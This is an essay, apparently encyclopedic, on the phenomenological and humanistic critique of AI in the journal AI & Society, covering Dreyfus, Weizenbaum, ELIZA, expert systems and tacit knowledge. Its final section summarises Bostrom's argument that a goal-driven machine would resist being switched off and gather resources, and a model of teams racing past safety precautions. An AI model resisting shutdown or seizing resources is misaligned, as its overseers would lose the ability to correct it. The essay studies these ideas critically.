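# The phenomenological and humanistic critique of artificial intelligence in the journal AI &amp; Society

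## Dreyfus, Weizenbaum and the founding of the journal, 1965–1987

*AI & Society* is a Springer academic journal on artificial intelligence and its effects on work, culture and public life. Karamjit Gill of the University of Brighton launched it in 1987 with a group of engineers, philosophers and computer scientists. One line of criticism of AI has recurred in the journal from the start. The critics hold that skilled people rely on their bodies, on knowledge they could never fully put into words, and on judgment, the ability to decide what a particular situation requires in light of experience and values. They say none of this reduces to calculation, which means applying a formal procedure to data to reach a result.

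The critics took much of their vocabulary from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it, and chiefly from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. In this literature, embodiment means that intelligence depends on having a living body that acts in a world. Tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, is what a person knows how to do but cannot fully put into words. The critics first targeted symbolic AI, the attempt to build intelligence from explicit symbols and hand-written rules, which dominated the field until the late 1980s.

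Two members of the journal's first advisory board supplied the main arguments. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, argued that symbolic AI could not produce general intelligence. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that people ought not to hand certain tasks to computers, even if computers could perform them.

### Dreyfus's critique of symbolic AI

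Dreyfus taught philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, recounts that students told Dreyfus the computer had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and RAND hired Dreyfus to assess the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He reported that their programs solved specific problems but gave no insight into intelligence. RAND released the report in 1965 over Newell and Simon's objections, as "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". As Dreyfus told the story, the alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and that success led them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

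Dreyfus made his full case in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a reissue of his 1972 book with a new introduction. In it, he traced AI researchers' confidence to four assumptions.

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using some equivalent of on/off switches. Dreyfus left this question to the neurophysiologists and thought they had already answered it: a nerve cell either fires or does not, but the rate of firing, which varies continuously, seemed to carry the information.

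The psychological assumption is that the mind works on bits of information according to formal rules. Dreyfus found the evidence for this thin. Newell and Simon had compared a program's steps with those that a single person reported while solving the same problem, and even there they noted five exceptions. Dreyfus also argued that a rule can correctly describe what a skilled person does without being a rule that the person follows, just as planets do not solve the differential equations that astronomers use to describe their orbits.

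A defender of symbolic AI can accept all this and reply that rules might still reproduce intelligent behaviour, however people manage it. That reply depends on two assumptions, and Dreyfus aimed his main argument at them. The epistemological assumption is that logical relations can express whatever people understand. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of logically independent facts, so a programmer can list what matters without first knowing the situation.

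Dreyfus began with an example by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. In it, a child looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers see at once that the pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought they drew on what they know about the sizes of pens and boxes, and that people know far too many such facts for any machine to hold. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, answered that a programmer could build in some common-sense physics. Dreyfus disagreed with both men. He accepted that a machine might one day store and search a vast number of facts, but argued that the facts alone do not determine their significance. If someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, for example, the box may well be inside a fountain pen.

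So the program has to recognise the situation from its features alone. The possible features are endless, such as the number of people present, the temperature and the day of the week. To know which of them matter, the program needs a wider context. (At a social gathering, clothes usually matter and the number of insects in the room does not.) But it must recognise the wider context by features too, which requires a still wider context. A programmer could stop this regress by finding features that mean the same in every situation, but nobody had found any. The alternative was to write down the widest context, the whole human way of life. Dreyfus thought that hopeless because people are already in this context and never recognise it from outside. They carry a sense of what is worth noticing from one moment to the next.

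He did consider one solution to the regress, which was to give a machine the first reflexes of a baby and let it learn the rest. This, he wrote, "might be a way out", but no AI project of the time was trying it, and he could not see how fixed responses would ever become flexible. The concession is a large one, because the regress is a problem for rules that a programmer has to write in advance and a much weaker objection to a machine that learns.

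Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they have bodies and needs. Following Merleau-Ponty, he described perception as a bodily skill. A hazy layer on an apple looks like dust if we take the apple for wax and like moisture if we take it for fresh fruit, so how we see the whole determines how we see the detail. To learn the feel of silk, a person has to learn how to move the hand. A blind man stops noticing his cane and feels the objects at its tip. These people go by whether they are coping with the thing in front of them, rather than by checking a list of features, and what counts as coping changes with their purpose.

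Dreyfus held that needs determine what is relevant and that a programmer could not copy them into a table of goals. A man who falls in love discovers a need for a particular woman that he did not have before. Cultures change in a similar way, as when heroism came to look like pride with Christianity. A machine with human intelligence would therefore have to have a body and share in a culture.

Dreyfus's claim that the mind needs a body is the weakest part of his case. Brey complains that Dreyfus never made clear whether a mind needs a body to think or only to learn to think. The first is implausible for abstract thought, since people who lose the use of their limbs can still reason. The second is better supported, because children first use words and numbers for things they see and handle. But this evidence is about human development, and another kind of system might acquire the same abilities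 differently.

In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that symbolic AI had failed but that this did not show it to be impossible, since "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof". He called it a degenerating research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a line of work that starts with striking results in a small domain and then stalls on problems its methods cannot handle. He had no objection in principle to an artificial agent with a body, provided its components were sufficiently like human ones. He also accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, were not the kind of system he had attacked. He admitted that for years he had lacked an argument that symbols could not capture know-how. His brother's account of how people acquire a skill in stages later gave him one.

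The older chapters are not always so careful. In one, Dreyfus wrote that there were "in principle reasons why artificial intelligence can never be completely realized", if his description of human intelligence was correct. In another, he claimed only that the human way of being in a situation could not be programmed with "presently conceivable techniques". The second claim fits his evidence better, which was a decade of stalled work on translation, chess and pattern recognition. He conceded that only experiment could show how far better machines and programs would get.

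### ELIZA and its reception

Dreyfus thought Weizenbaum was the only AI researcher who seemed aware of the problem of context. Weizenbaum had encountered it while writing ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English.

Weizenbaum (1966) explained how his program ELIZA worked. A script supplies a ranked list of keywords. The program scans the user's sentence from left to right, selects the highest-ranked keyword it finds, and uses the punctuation to cut the input down to a single phrase. It then tries the templates that belong to that keyword. One template looks for "you", any number of words, and then "me". It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule discards the first piece and inserts the third into a stock frame, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". Any other words between "you" and "me" would be inserted in the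 same way, whatever they meant. If the program finds no keyword, it prints a generic remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

In Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA, the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here", and the program returns the clause with the pronouns switched. When the user adds that the boyfriend says "I'm depressed much of the time", ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear it. Much later the user types only "Bullies", which evidently matches nothing in the script, and the program prints a question about whether the boyfriend has something to do with it. The question makes the program seem like a listener who has been thinking.

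The script imitated a psychotherapist using Carl Rogers's method, which encouraged patients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose the role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient supplies the background knowledge and the insight.

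Weizenbaum opened the paper by remarking that once someone explains a program in plain language "its magic crumbles away", and he hoped that readers would put ELIZA on the shelf with the curios. Instead, people took it more seriously than he had hoped. In the best-known episode, his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The story is included in avdi.codes' *012 Computer Power and Human Reason* (2023), a recorded reading from his later book. According to Gill's *From judgment to calculation* (2019), psychoanalysts were enthusiastic too. They saw a remedy for the shortage of therapists, with one computer handling several hundred patients an hour. On this view, a human therapist was already an information processor who applied decision rules. Angus's *Wisdom and Machines* (1979) notes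 that many readers also took ELIZA for a general solution to the problem of understanding language, which Weizenbaum had never offered.

Gill concludes that ELIZA shows the Turing test to be unsatisfactory. In that test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and has to tell which is which. Gill draws this conclusion too quickly, because the secretary knew she was typing to a program and was not trying to find anything out. ELIZA is good evidence that people readily credit a machine with understanding it lacks, but it is not evidence about whether some other machine understands.

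### Judgment and calculation

*Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985) reports that the reception of ELIZA moved Weizenbaum to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He was most alarmed by the picture of human beings that the psychoanalysts had accepted so easily. He thought this picture was older than the computer, which had only strengthened it. The book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, describes the change he had in mind. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces this contrast between judgment and calculation to the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had written that government policymakers "did not judge; they calculated".

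Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, collects the passages in which Weizenbaum draws the distinction. Weizenbaum wrote that a computer's decision does not deserve the name of judgment, because it would be "a logical process which could have only one outcome". This criterion is weak, since a programmer can add chance to a program and a wise judge might give the same verdict every time. Weizenbaum's better argument concerns the basis of a decision. In Gill's summary, some human knowledge is bodily, people gain some of it only because other people have treated them as human beings, and human memory, unlike a computer's store, gives rise to hopes and fears. A machine without that history would therefore have to decide on other grounds.

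Weizenbaum then argued that the limits on the use of computers are moral, so no technical result can settle them. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of their decisions may even be correct, but those decisions would rest "always and necessarily" on grounds that nobody ought to accept. He had given a further reason in 1972, which Berry quotes: when a computer decides, nobody is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and the person affected has no basis on which to challenge it.

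Weizenbaum most feared what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason, the habit of treating every question as one about means. The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells his example of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines.

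Contemporaries recognized that the book's main concern was moral. In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Buchanan (1976) called it a book about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

Weizenbaum's phrase "always and necessarily" makes his objection permanent, but he also wrote that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". The word "now" makes this second argument depend on the state of the art, so it would no longer hold if someone built a wise computer.

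Weizenbaum preferred to avoid questions about what AI could do. In an interview with Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he called debating technical feasibility with AI enthusiasts "a losing game". He was equally critical of humanists who took comfort in AI's failures, because they made the machine the measure of the human being. This criticism applies to some of Dreyfus's admirers, but not quite to Dreyfus, who had warned that the risk lay in "subintelligent human beings" rather than superintelligent computers.

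Dreyfus argued that rule-based programs cannot do certain things, while Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain things, so the two claims have to be judged on different evidence. A machine that does what Dreyfus said no rule-based program could do is evidence against him, unless his defenders can show that it is not a rule-based program. The same machine does not affect Weizenbaum's claim. But his claim depends on a moral premise about who should decide a prison sentence or a course of treatment and on what grounds, and someone who cares only about getting the correct result will reject that premise.

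### The founding of the journal

Most of the journal's early history comes from editorials that Gill, its founder and editor, wrote about thirty years later. They are affectionate, and they differ slightly on how the journal began. *Transformative engagement* (Gill 2016) starts with a 1981 project at Brighton on interactive tools for children with learning difficulties, and with a 1983 conference on "Artificial Intelligence for Society", where someone suggested a humanistic forum on AI. In his 2019 editorial, Gill credits Weizenbaum with inspiring him to launch a journal when Gill visited MIT in 1985. The two accounts are compatible if the visit turned a loose idea into a plan. Weizenbaum then took the plan to Dreyfus, to the computer scientist Terry Winograd and to David Noble. He also brought Gill to the MIT Media Lab to meet Minsky, whose colleague Seymour Papert joined the journal's advisory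 board.

The British contribution came from a movement for human-centred technology, whose members wanted machines to serve the skill of their users. Mike Cooley, an engineer and the author of *Architect or Bee?*, ran networks for "socially useful" technology at the Greater London Enterprise Board, a public development agency. Through these networks he brought together the scholars who founded the journal in July 1986. Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer and another founder, wanted a science that explains by purpose as well as by cause. Gill names Cooley's and Rosenbrock's books, together with Weizenbaum's, as the journal's seminal writings. Scandinavia contributed a tradition of research on working life, conducted alongside trade unions, and Bo Göranzon of Sweden, who led a network on language, culture and AI. The other European contributions were German work on the humanisation of labour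 and an Italian group around Massimo Negrotti.

Dreyfus and Weizenbaum gave the journal its best-known arguments, but not all of its founders were critics of AI. Margaret Boden, who had chaired the 1983 conference with the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett, was a pioneer of the field and used computational ideas to explain the mind. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, defended the view that a machine could have a mind. Alan Bundy worked on automated reasoning, and Richard Ennals had been a manager in Alvey, the British government's advanced computing research programme.

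AI & Society launched in 1987 at a Seattle workshop on computers and social responsibility that Winograd hosted with Doug Schuler. In its first years, the journal concentrated on expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's decisions using rules supplied by specialists.

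## Expert systems and the limits of written rules, 1987–2007

Programmers called knowledge engineers built expert systems by interviewing a specialist and turning the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, draw this conclusion". They then ran the program on real cases, showed the specialist its mistakes, and changed or added rules until the results were good enough. DENDRAL, one of the earliest expert systems, worked out the structure of a molecule from the output of a mass spectrograph. MYCIN used blood test results to make a diagnosis and estimate its reliability.

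Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, quote Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist behind DENDRAL, on what such a program needs. It needs both the facts in the textbooks and heuristics, the rules of thumb that specialists pick up in practice. The facts were easy to get, but the heuristics were a bottleneck because specialists often could not state them. Feigenbaum compared expertise to tying a shoe. A child has to think about every step, but after enough practice the knowledge is "compiled" and needs no attention. If he is right, the rules are still in the specialist's head and can be extracted, though slowly.

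Companies had a good reason to pay for that work. Göranzon, Hammarén and Ennals recall in *Dialogue, Skill and Tacit Knowledge* (2006) that many people imagined a firm could keep using its experts' knowledge after the experts had left.

Feigenbaum also reported that when he suggested a rule to specialists, they would agree with it and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or chip designs would know it wasn't true. At that point, he wrote, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases". He saw this as an obstacle to the work, but Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought it accurately described what experts know.

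### From Socrates to Newell and Simon

Dreyfus brought this argument to the journal in 1988, after a talk in Stockholm that, as Gill recalls, was titled "Is Socrates to Blame For Cognitivism?" Cognitivism is the view that thinking is the processing of mental symbols according to rules. *The socratic and platonic basis of cognitivism* (Dreyfus 1988) traced this view to Socrates' assumption that intelligence rests on principles. In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet, what makes an act pious. Euthyphro gives examples but cannot supply the rule behind them, which is what Socrates wants. Socrates got the same result from craftsmen, poets and statesmen, and concluded that none of them knew anything.

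On Dreyfus's reading, Plato added that the principles must be strict rules that do not depend on any background understanding people take for granted. Plato also held that experts, at least in mathematics and morals, could not state the principles because they had learned them in another life and forgotten them. Dreyfus regarded Feigenbaum's idea of compiled knowledge as a modern version of this explanation.

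*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a companion essay by Dreyfus and Dreyfus from the same year, describes the later steps. Thomas Hobbes held that reasoning is reckoning, the adding up of parcels. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted an alphabet of human thought, and he believed that even the unwritten skills of the trades were theories that someone could write down. Newell and Simon turned this tradition into a testable hypothesis. They proposed that a physical symbol system, a device that manipulates symbols by formal rules, has everything general intelligence requires, and that anything intelligent will prove to be such a system.

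Wallace Matson, a colleague of Dreyfus's at Berkeley, and Adam Leite replied in the journal *Philosophy* with *Socrates' Critique of Cognitivism* (1991). They accept that Socrates looked for something common to all pious or all brave acts, but deny that this has to be a checklist. They argue that recognising it may take judgment and insight, and that judgment is not "electronically replaceable". They also point out that Socrates sometimes uses counterexamples to refute rules. When the general Laches defines courage as holding one's position in the line, for instance, Socrates brings up cavalry who fight while retreating. Matson and Leite even find in Plato a model of how people acquire skill that they call "amazingly similar" to Dreyfus's.

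By then Dreyfus himself was less sure of the history. In *Socratic and platonic sources of cognitivism* (1991), he called it a "tentative foray" and attributed the full consequences to Plato rather than Socrates. If Matson and Leite are right, Dreyfus traced cognitivism to the wrong ancestor. Hobbes and Leibniz still fit his history well, and his account of skill does not depend on who first made the mistake.

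### The five stages of skill

Dreyfus thought that adults who learn a skill from an instructor move from rules to particular cases, whereas the traditional view is that learners start with cases and gradually abstract rules from them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe five stages of learning a skill, and a learner driver passes through all of them.

The novice driver gets rules based on features that anyone can recognise without experience, such as shifting into second gear when the speedometer reads ten miles an hour. After some time on the road, the advanced beginner learns to recognise features that nobody can define properly. She shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, and she can tell a drunk driver from one who is impatient but alert. She learns this better from a few good examples than from any description.

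By the competent stage, the driver notices more than she can deal with, so she has to choose a plan to narrow down what she attends to. Leaving the motorway on a curved exit, she considers her speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, and decides that she is going too fast. She then has to choose whether to ease off the accelerator or brake. No instructor could have given her a rule for every such curve, so she feels responsible for the outcome, and is relieved if she gets round or shaken if she starts to skid.

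The brothers thought that progress beyond this stage depends on those feelings. A driver who has nearly caused a crash may adopt a stricter rule about overtaking, and on their account that driver will stay competent and timid. A driver who takes the fright to heart without analysing it will be less likely to overtake in a similar situation, and has a better chance of becoming an expert. A proficient driver approaching a curve in the rain feels in her body that she is going too fast, but still has to work out what to do about it. An expert's brain has sorted curves into finer and finer classes, each with its own response, so her foot comes off the accelerator without her having to work anything out. Dreyfus used the term "skilled coping" for expert action that responds to the situation without deliberation and without consulting rules.

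If this is right, knowledge engineers were asking experts for something they do not have. An expert who has to state rules can only give the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. A program with those rules will outperform a human beginner, because it applies them faster and never omits one, but it will be competent at best.

The brothers had two pieces of evidence beyond their own descriptions. The first was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who began work on it in 1947 and took his heuristics from master players. It once defeated a state champion, who then won six games in a row by mail. After 35 years of work, it could beat any amateur but was not a champion. The second was an experiment by Stuart Dreyfus with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan added numbers he heard at about one per second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker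 master. He more than held his own over a series of games.

Kaplan's games show that a strong player can do without conscious calculation. They don't show that he does without rules, because compiled rules would also run without attention. Massimo Negrotti, one of the journal's founders, later raised the same objection to the whole model. The case against compiled rules therefore rests mostly on the failure of expert systems to match their experts. That failure proves less than Dreyfus wanted, because it concerns the rules that specialists give in interviews, and a programmer can use rules that no expert ever followed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no grandmaster does.

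### Göranzon on rules and examples

While Dreyfus described a single person learning, Bo Göranzon and his Swedish colleagues studied workplaces. They took their philosophy mainly from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Göranzon's "The Practice of the Use of Computers" appeared in the journal's first volume in 1987.

He started from Wittgenstein's comparison of knowing how high Mont Blanc is, how people use the word "game", and how a clarinet sounds. Anyone who knows the height can say it, but nobody can convey in words how a clarinet sounds to someone who has never heard one. *2.1 Experiential knowledge* explains that the philosopher Tore Nordenstam took these to be examples of three kinds of knowledge, and that Göranzon followed him. Propositional knowledge is what members of a profession have put into theories, methods and regulations, and a student can get it from books. Practical knowledge, or skill,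 comes from doing the work. Knowledge of familiarity comes from studying the examples that colleagues and predecessors pass on.

Göranzon's main claim was that propositional knowledge is useless without skill and familiarity with cases, because people rely on both to interpret a theory or a regulation. If an organisation removes them, he argued, it loses its propositional knowledge as well. A computer printout is raw material until someone qualified in the practice has interpreted it.

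Göranzon supported this with Wittgenstein's discussion of what it means to follow a rule. Suppose a teacher writes 2, 4, 6 and asks a pupil to continue. The obvious answer is 8, but a formula can be found to fit any other number. The teacher could add a second rule to explain the first, but the pupil might misread that one as well. People agree on 8 because they have had the same training and share a sense of how to go on. Göranzon concluded that a learner guesses the next step from examples until the guesses come out right, and that nobody could follow a rule entirely alone. He distinguished routine practice from development practice. In routine practice, which suits computers, closed rules describe the work completely. In development practice, the rules are open to interpretation and people learn mainly from examples.

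Wittgenstein's point matters for computers when a case comes up that the people who wrote a rule did not foresee. The program fixes what the machine does next, so the machine does not get stuck where the pupil does, but nothing in the rule ensures that it will go on as they would have done.

One of Göranzon's examples shows where he disagreed with people who were otherwise on his side. The carpenter Thomas Tempte had described Gösta, a boat builder on Sweden's west coast, who taught by doing the job and adding a few words, often an anecdote about a craftsman who had done it wrong. Tempte thought Gösta taught this way because his trade had never developed a tradition of putting knowledge into words. Göranzon objected that this explanation assumes everything can be put into words. He thought no one could do more than demonstrate the work and comment briefly on it.

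The disagreement matters because the knowledge engineer has some hope under Tempte's version and none under Göranzon's. The example fits both. Words clearly help with some skills of this kind. In a later essay, Göranzon quotes a speaker at a 1986 road-safety conference who put beginners' accident risk at eight to ten times that of experienced drivers. The remedy was to have young drivers say aloud what they were looking at while an experienced teacher noted what they missed. The speaker reported a real improvement in observation, though the teacher was pointing out particular things on the road, not reciting rules.

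### Light meters, forest data and nursing

Göranzon's most detailed case is a text by the photographer Peter Gullers about judging light. Gullers considers the season, the time of day, and whether the sun is coming through cloud or leaves. In a rolling mill, he notices the contrast between the daylight from the roof and the sooty air, the red glow of the hot steel, and the hammers shaking the camera. He remembers similar places and the mistakes he made there, including what he found out later in the darkroom. Very little of this is conscious, and his thumb and index finger turn the exposure knob to a setting that "feels right".

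An automatic camera does this with a built-in program that the photographer can neither see nor change. Gullers complained that the program took no account of whether it was day or night or of what was in the picture. That was a fair criticism of the cameras of 1984, but a better program could fix the problem. He also wrote that people who let the camera judge the light lose the ability to judge it themselves, and their sensitivity to shades of light becomes blunted. He expected their skill in composing and printing pictures to wither too.

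*2.1 Experiential knowledge* objects to Gullers's explanation, in which the photographer compares the scene with pictures in his memory. Wittgenstein had argued against this sort of private inner object. *2.1 Experiential knowledge* proposes instead that the skill lies in how a person perceives and handles the situation, whether or not any picture comes to mind. This seems right to the extent that people often recognise a sound they could not call up at will, but it does not address Gullers's two complaints.

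The forest-valuation case is closer to an expert system. Per Svensson led the development of a computer system that Sweden's agricultural administration used to value forests. The program checked incoming data against rules and reported errors, but the data varied too much for it to catch everything, so the staff had to find the rest. Experienced staff found errors at a speed new employees could not comprehend. When asked how they did it, they answered, "I see that it is an error."

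Svensson's organisation tried to write this knowledge down in a catalogue that listed every imaginable error, how the program reported it and what to do about it. New staff found the catalogue frightening and not very useful. Experienced staff worked faster and more surely without it. Göranzon took this as a clear example of knowledge that people can pass on only through analogies and concrete cases.

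The example is a good one, but a bad catalogue would have had much the same effect. A list of everything that could go wrong is hard to use, and ten well-chosen cases might have helped beginners more. The only evidence of who worked faster is also Svensson's impression. The example does support the narrower conclusion that people who knew the work well and wanted to document it could not write instructions as good as their own experience.

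Ingela Josefson, who worked with Göranzon at the Swedish Working Life Centre, was concerned about systems that did not yet exist. *The Nurse As An Engineer* (Josefson 2008), a reprint of a 1987 paper, notes that many countries had moved nurses' training from teaching hospitals to universities. This raised the question of what scientific knowledge nurses have, just as developers of expert systems for nursing needed an answer. Josefson argued that the theory of knowledge these developers chose would determine what they built.

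Hodges' Model's *'Nurse as Engineer' by Josefson* (2025) quotes Josefson's paper on the "engineering model" of nursing. In this model, the nurse collects data about the patient, makes a diagnosis, sets objectives, picks the interventions most likely to meet them from a known repertoire, and checks the results. A programmer could easily begin to automate these steps. In a rival "non-routine" model, nobody can analyse how the nurse finds the answer, because the decision takes more judgment and intuition. The practical worry is that a nurse trained only in the engineering model will manage while the patient's symptoms match the handbook, but is likely to stick to it even when they don't, because she lacks experience.

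Josefson's paper makes the choice between the models seem important, but it does not establish which one describes good nurses. The nursing researcher Patricia Benner proposed a theory of stages from novice to expert in 1984. A later review, *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, found data both for and against it.

### Dependence on machines

Gullers's second complaint, that people lose a skill when a machine exercises it for them, was the first appearance of this claim in the journal. Twenty years later, Mike Cooley built a broader argument around it in "From judgment to calculation". His article appeared in the journal's birthday issue of 2007, whose theme was Weizenbaum's contrast between judgment and calculation (McCarty 2007, *new publication*, lists the contents).

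Cooley argued that people accept a process as scientific only if it is predictable, repeatable and quantifiable. That standard leaves out intuition, subjective judgment and tacit knowledge. As professions adopt it, their members come to depend on the machine, in some cases so completely that they can no longer question its result. Cooley thought that tolerating this dependence could amount to abandoning professional responsibility. He also repeated a saying that the people who use computers best know roughly what the answer will be before the calculation.

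That saying describes the most serious version of the problem. To notice that a result is wrong, a professional needs a rough idea of the right one, and she gets that idea from doing such work herself. If the machine does all of it, she loses the ability to check the machine's results. This is worse than losing an obsolete skill, because she needs this one precisely when the machine fails.

Göranzon's essay "Tacit knowledge and risks", also in the birthday issue, gives an example from the Norwegian oil industry. An engineer with many years' experience of drilling slurry complained that young graduates sat at the computer when they should have been walking around the platform, looking at the slurry and smelling it. They keyed in raw data and read out new figures, but had "no feeling for them". The engineer may be right, though experienced people tend to say such things about the young. The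 graduates had never had this feeling, so the complaint is about how people learn rather than about the loss of skill.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought expertise was in danger even without computers, because institutions demand explicit reasons. Their example is a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and is certain that a particular bullet came from a particular gun. A jury will ignore him unless he talks about individual marks and the rules that connect them to the barrel, and he is no expert at explaining his judgment that way. The brothers wanted juries to rely on a witness's record and good judgment instead.

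This example counts against their argument. On their own model, intuition becomes reliable because the learner experiences the outcomes of thousands of cases. The driver on the exit ramp finds out within seconds whether he was right, but a ballistics witness may seldom find out. The witness's certainty could therefore be worth very little, and a jury that asks for reasons is being sensible.

### Learning from examples

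Almost all the evidence in these papers is what practitioners said about their own work. Nobody timed the forest staff with and without the catalogue, or tested photographers before and after they bought an automatic camera. The term "tacit knowledge" is also used inconsistently. In *'Tacit knowledge'*, Gourlay found eight different uses of it in empirical research, some of which covered things that people knew explicitly.

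Still, people in unrelated trades gave similar accounts, and so did Feigenbaum, who had every reason to want the opposite. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence that interviewing specialists and writing down what they said would not produce expert performance.

They do not show that a machine cannot have such skills. When the forest staff said that they just saw the error, Svensson explained that they remembered earlier cases like it. A machine that learned from earlier cases might do the same, and by 1988 Dreyfus knew of a candidate, neural networks, which need no hand-written rules. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had published a book on them in 1986, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which sold six thousand copies on its first day.

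In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the brothers welcomed this work. They discussed a network by Geoffrey Hinton that had learned family relationships. A few of its internal units roughly matched features that people use, such as generation or nationality, but most had no meaning that anyone could name. The brothers thought such networks might show that Heidegger and Wittgenstein were right that intelligent behaviour does not require a theory of the world.

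Dreyfus and Dreyfus doubted that neural networks would get very far, because generalization raises a problem like Wittgenstein's problem about rules. A trained network should treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but any set of examples fits many different types. If the network gives a surprising answer, it may have learned a different type from the one its designers intended. Designers addressed this by restricting which generalizations a network could make. Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that the intelligence was then the designer's, and that the network would have no common sense outside the situations the designer had in mind. They conjectured that, to generalize as people do, a network might need a brain-like structure as well as the body and needs that Hubert Dreyfus had called for in 1972. They did not discuss whether a vastly larger supply of human examples could achieve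 the same result.

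## Superintelligence and the reassessment of Dreyfus, 2016–2019

By 2016 deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, was making rapid progress. Public debate had turned to superintelligence, machine intelligence that exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, warned that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity. Some people thought such warnings were hysteria. White (2018) mentions in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* that in January 2016 an American technology think tank gave its annual Luddite Award to the scientists and public figures who had raised the alarm.

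### Gill's editorial on superintelligence

In *Artificial super intelligence*, Gill (2016) listed AI with synthetic biology and geoengineering among the technologies that promise great benefits but also pose existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of human societies. He wanted governments to regulate these risks even if no breakthrough seemed close.

Gill took from Bostrom the idea that AI might be the most dangerous technology of all, because machines that improve themselves could enslave or destroy people "if they so wished". In Gill's account, Bostrom doubts that anyone could control such machines, but thinks they would keep human-friendly values if programmers gave them the right ones. This is only roughly Bostrom's view, and Gill's reference list has nothing under Bostrom's name. In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Bostrom had argued that almost any goal gives a capable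 agent a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. That argument depends only on a machine pursuing a goal effectively, not on its being able to wish for anything, which a reader of Dreyfus might doubt.

Gill asked, as Dreyfus had, whether it was a mistake to believe that a machine reasoning by logical and probabilistic rules could think and act as people do. He also repeated a claim that artificial neurons could not match the speed or accuracy of the brain. This is a poor objection, since electronic circuits switch far faster than nerve cells. He dismissed the idea that humanity lives inside a computer simulation as a "computational fancy", although White took it seriously in a paper in the same volume.

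Gill also cited Edward Geist, who had argued that AI could threaten societies without superintelligence, just by making existing weapons faster, cheaper and deadlier and so upsetting the strategic balance between states. Geist also thought that a machine able to carry out elaborate plans without any self-awareness could be far more dangerous than a mechanical copy of a human mind. Gill turned to Seth Baum and Bruce Tonn for advice on confronting catastrophic threats of every kind. They had edited a collection on the subject and wanted to win over people who care little about the far future. The collection's survey of the threats found that actions appealing to "what people already care about" could probably address most of the total danger.

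Gill himself preferred that people and machines work together. He quoted a technology writer, Boyd, who held that the century's main issue was the balance between people and automation, not a takeover by machines. When jets replaced propeller aircraft, Boyd wrote, pilots had to learn what to leave to the automatic systems and what to do themselves. The F-35 goes further by connecting the pilot's helmet to sensors around the aircraft, so the pilot can look "through" the fuselage and may come to feel the plane as an extension of the body.

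Dreyfus had recommended something close to this in 1965. As White notes, he told researchers that they could do nothing "directly" to build machines with human-like intelligence and should aim for a symbiosis in which computers process discrete symbols in well-structured problems. But the pilot is a reassuring example because he or she still does some things better than the machine. In Bostrom's scenario, the machine is better at nearly everything, and it is unclear what the human partner would contribute.

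The same volume carried "Racing to the Precipice", in which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first such machine. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score, skill minus precautions, wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster becomes. Gill reports that the danger is greatest when taking risks matters more than skill, and that it grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and his co-authors contrasted this race with a nuclear arms race, because a country's own arsenal does not usually put it in direct danger, while an AI could harm the team that built it. They thought the closest comparison was a laboratory that accidentally releases a pathogen while hurrying to be first with a discovery.

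The model does not depend on whether machines understand anything, so a follower of Dreyfus could accept all of it and ask only whether anyone is close to the goal. Dreyfus thought nobody was, and compared reports of progress towards human-like AI to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards flying to the moon. The comparison is a fair warning against extrapolation, but Dreyfus was assuming that the existing method could not reach the goal, which was the point in dispute.

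### Judgment as coherence

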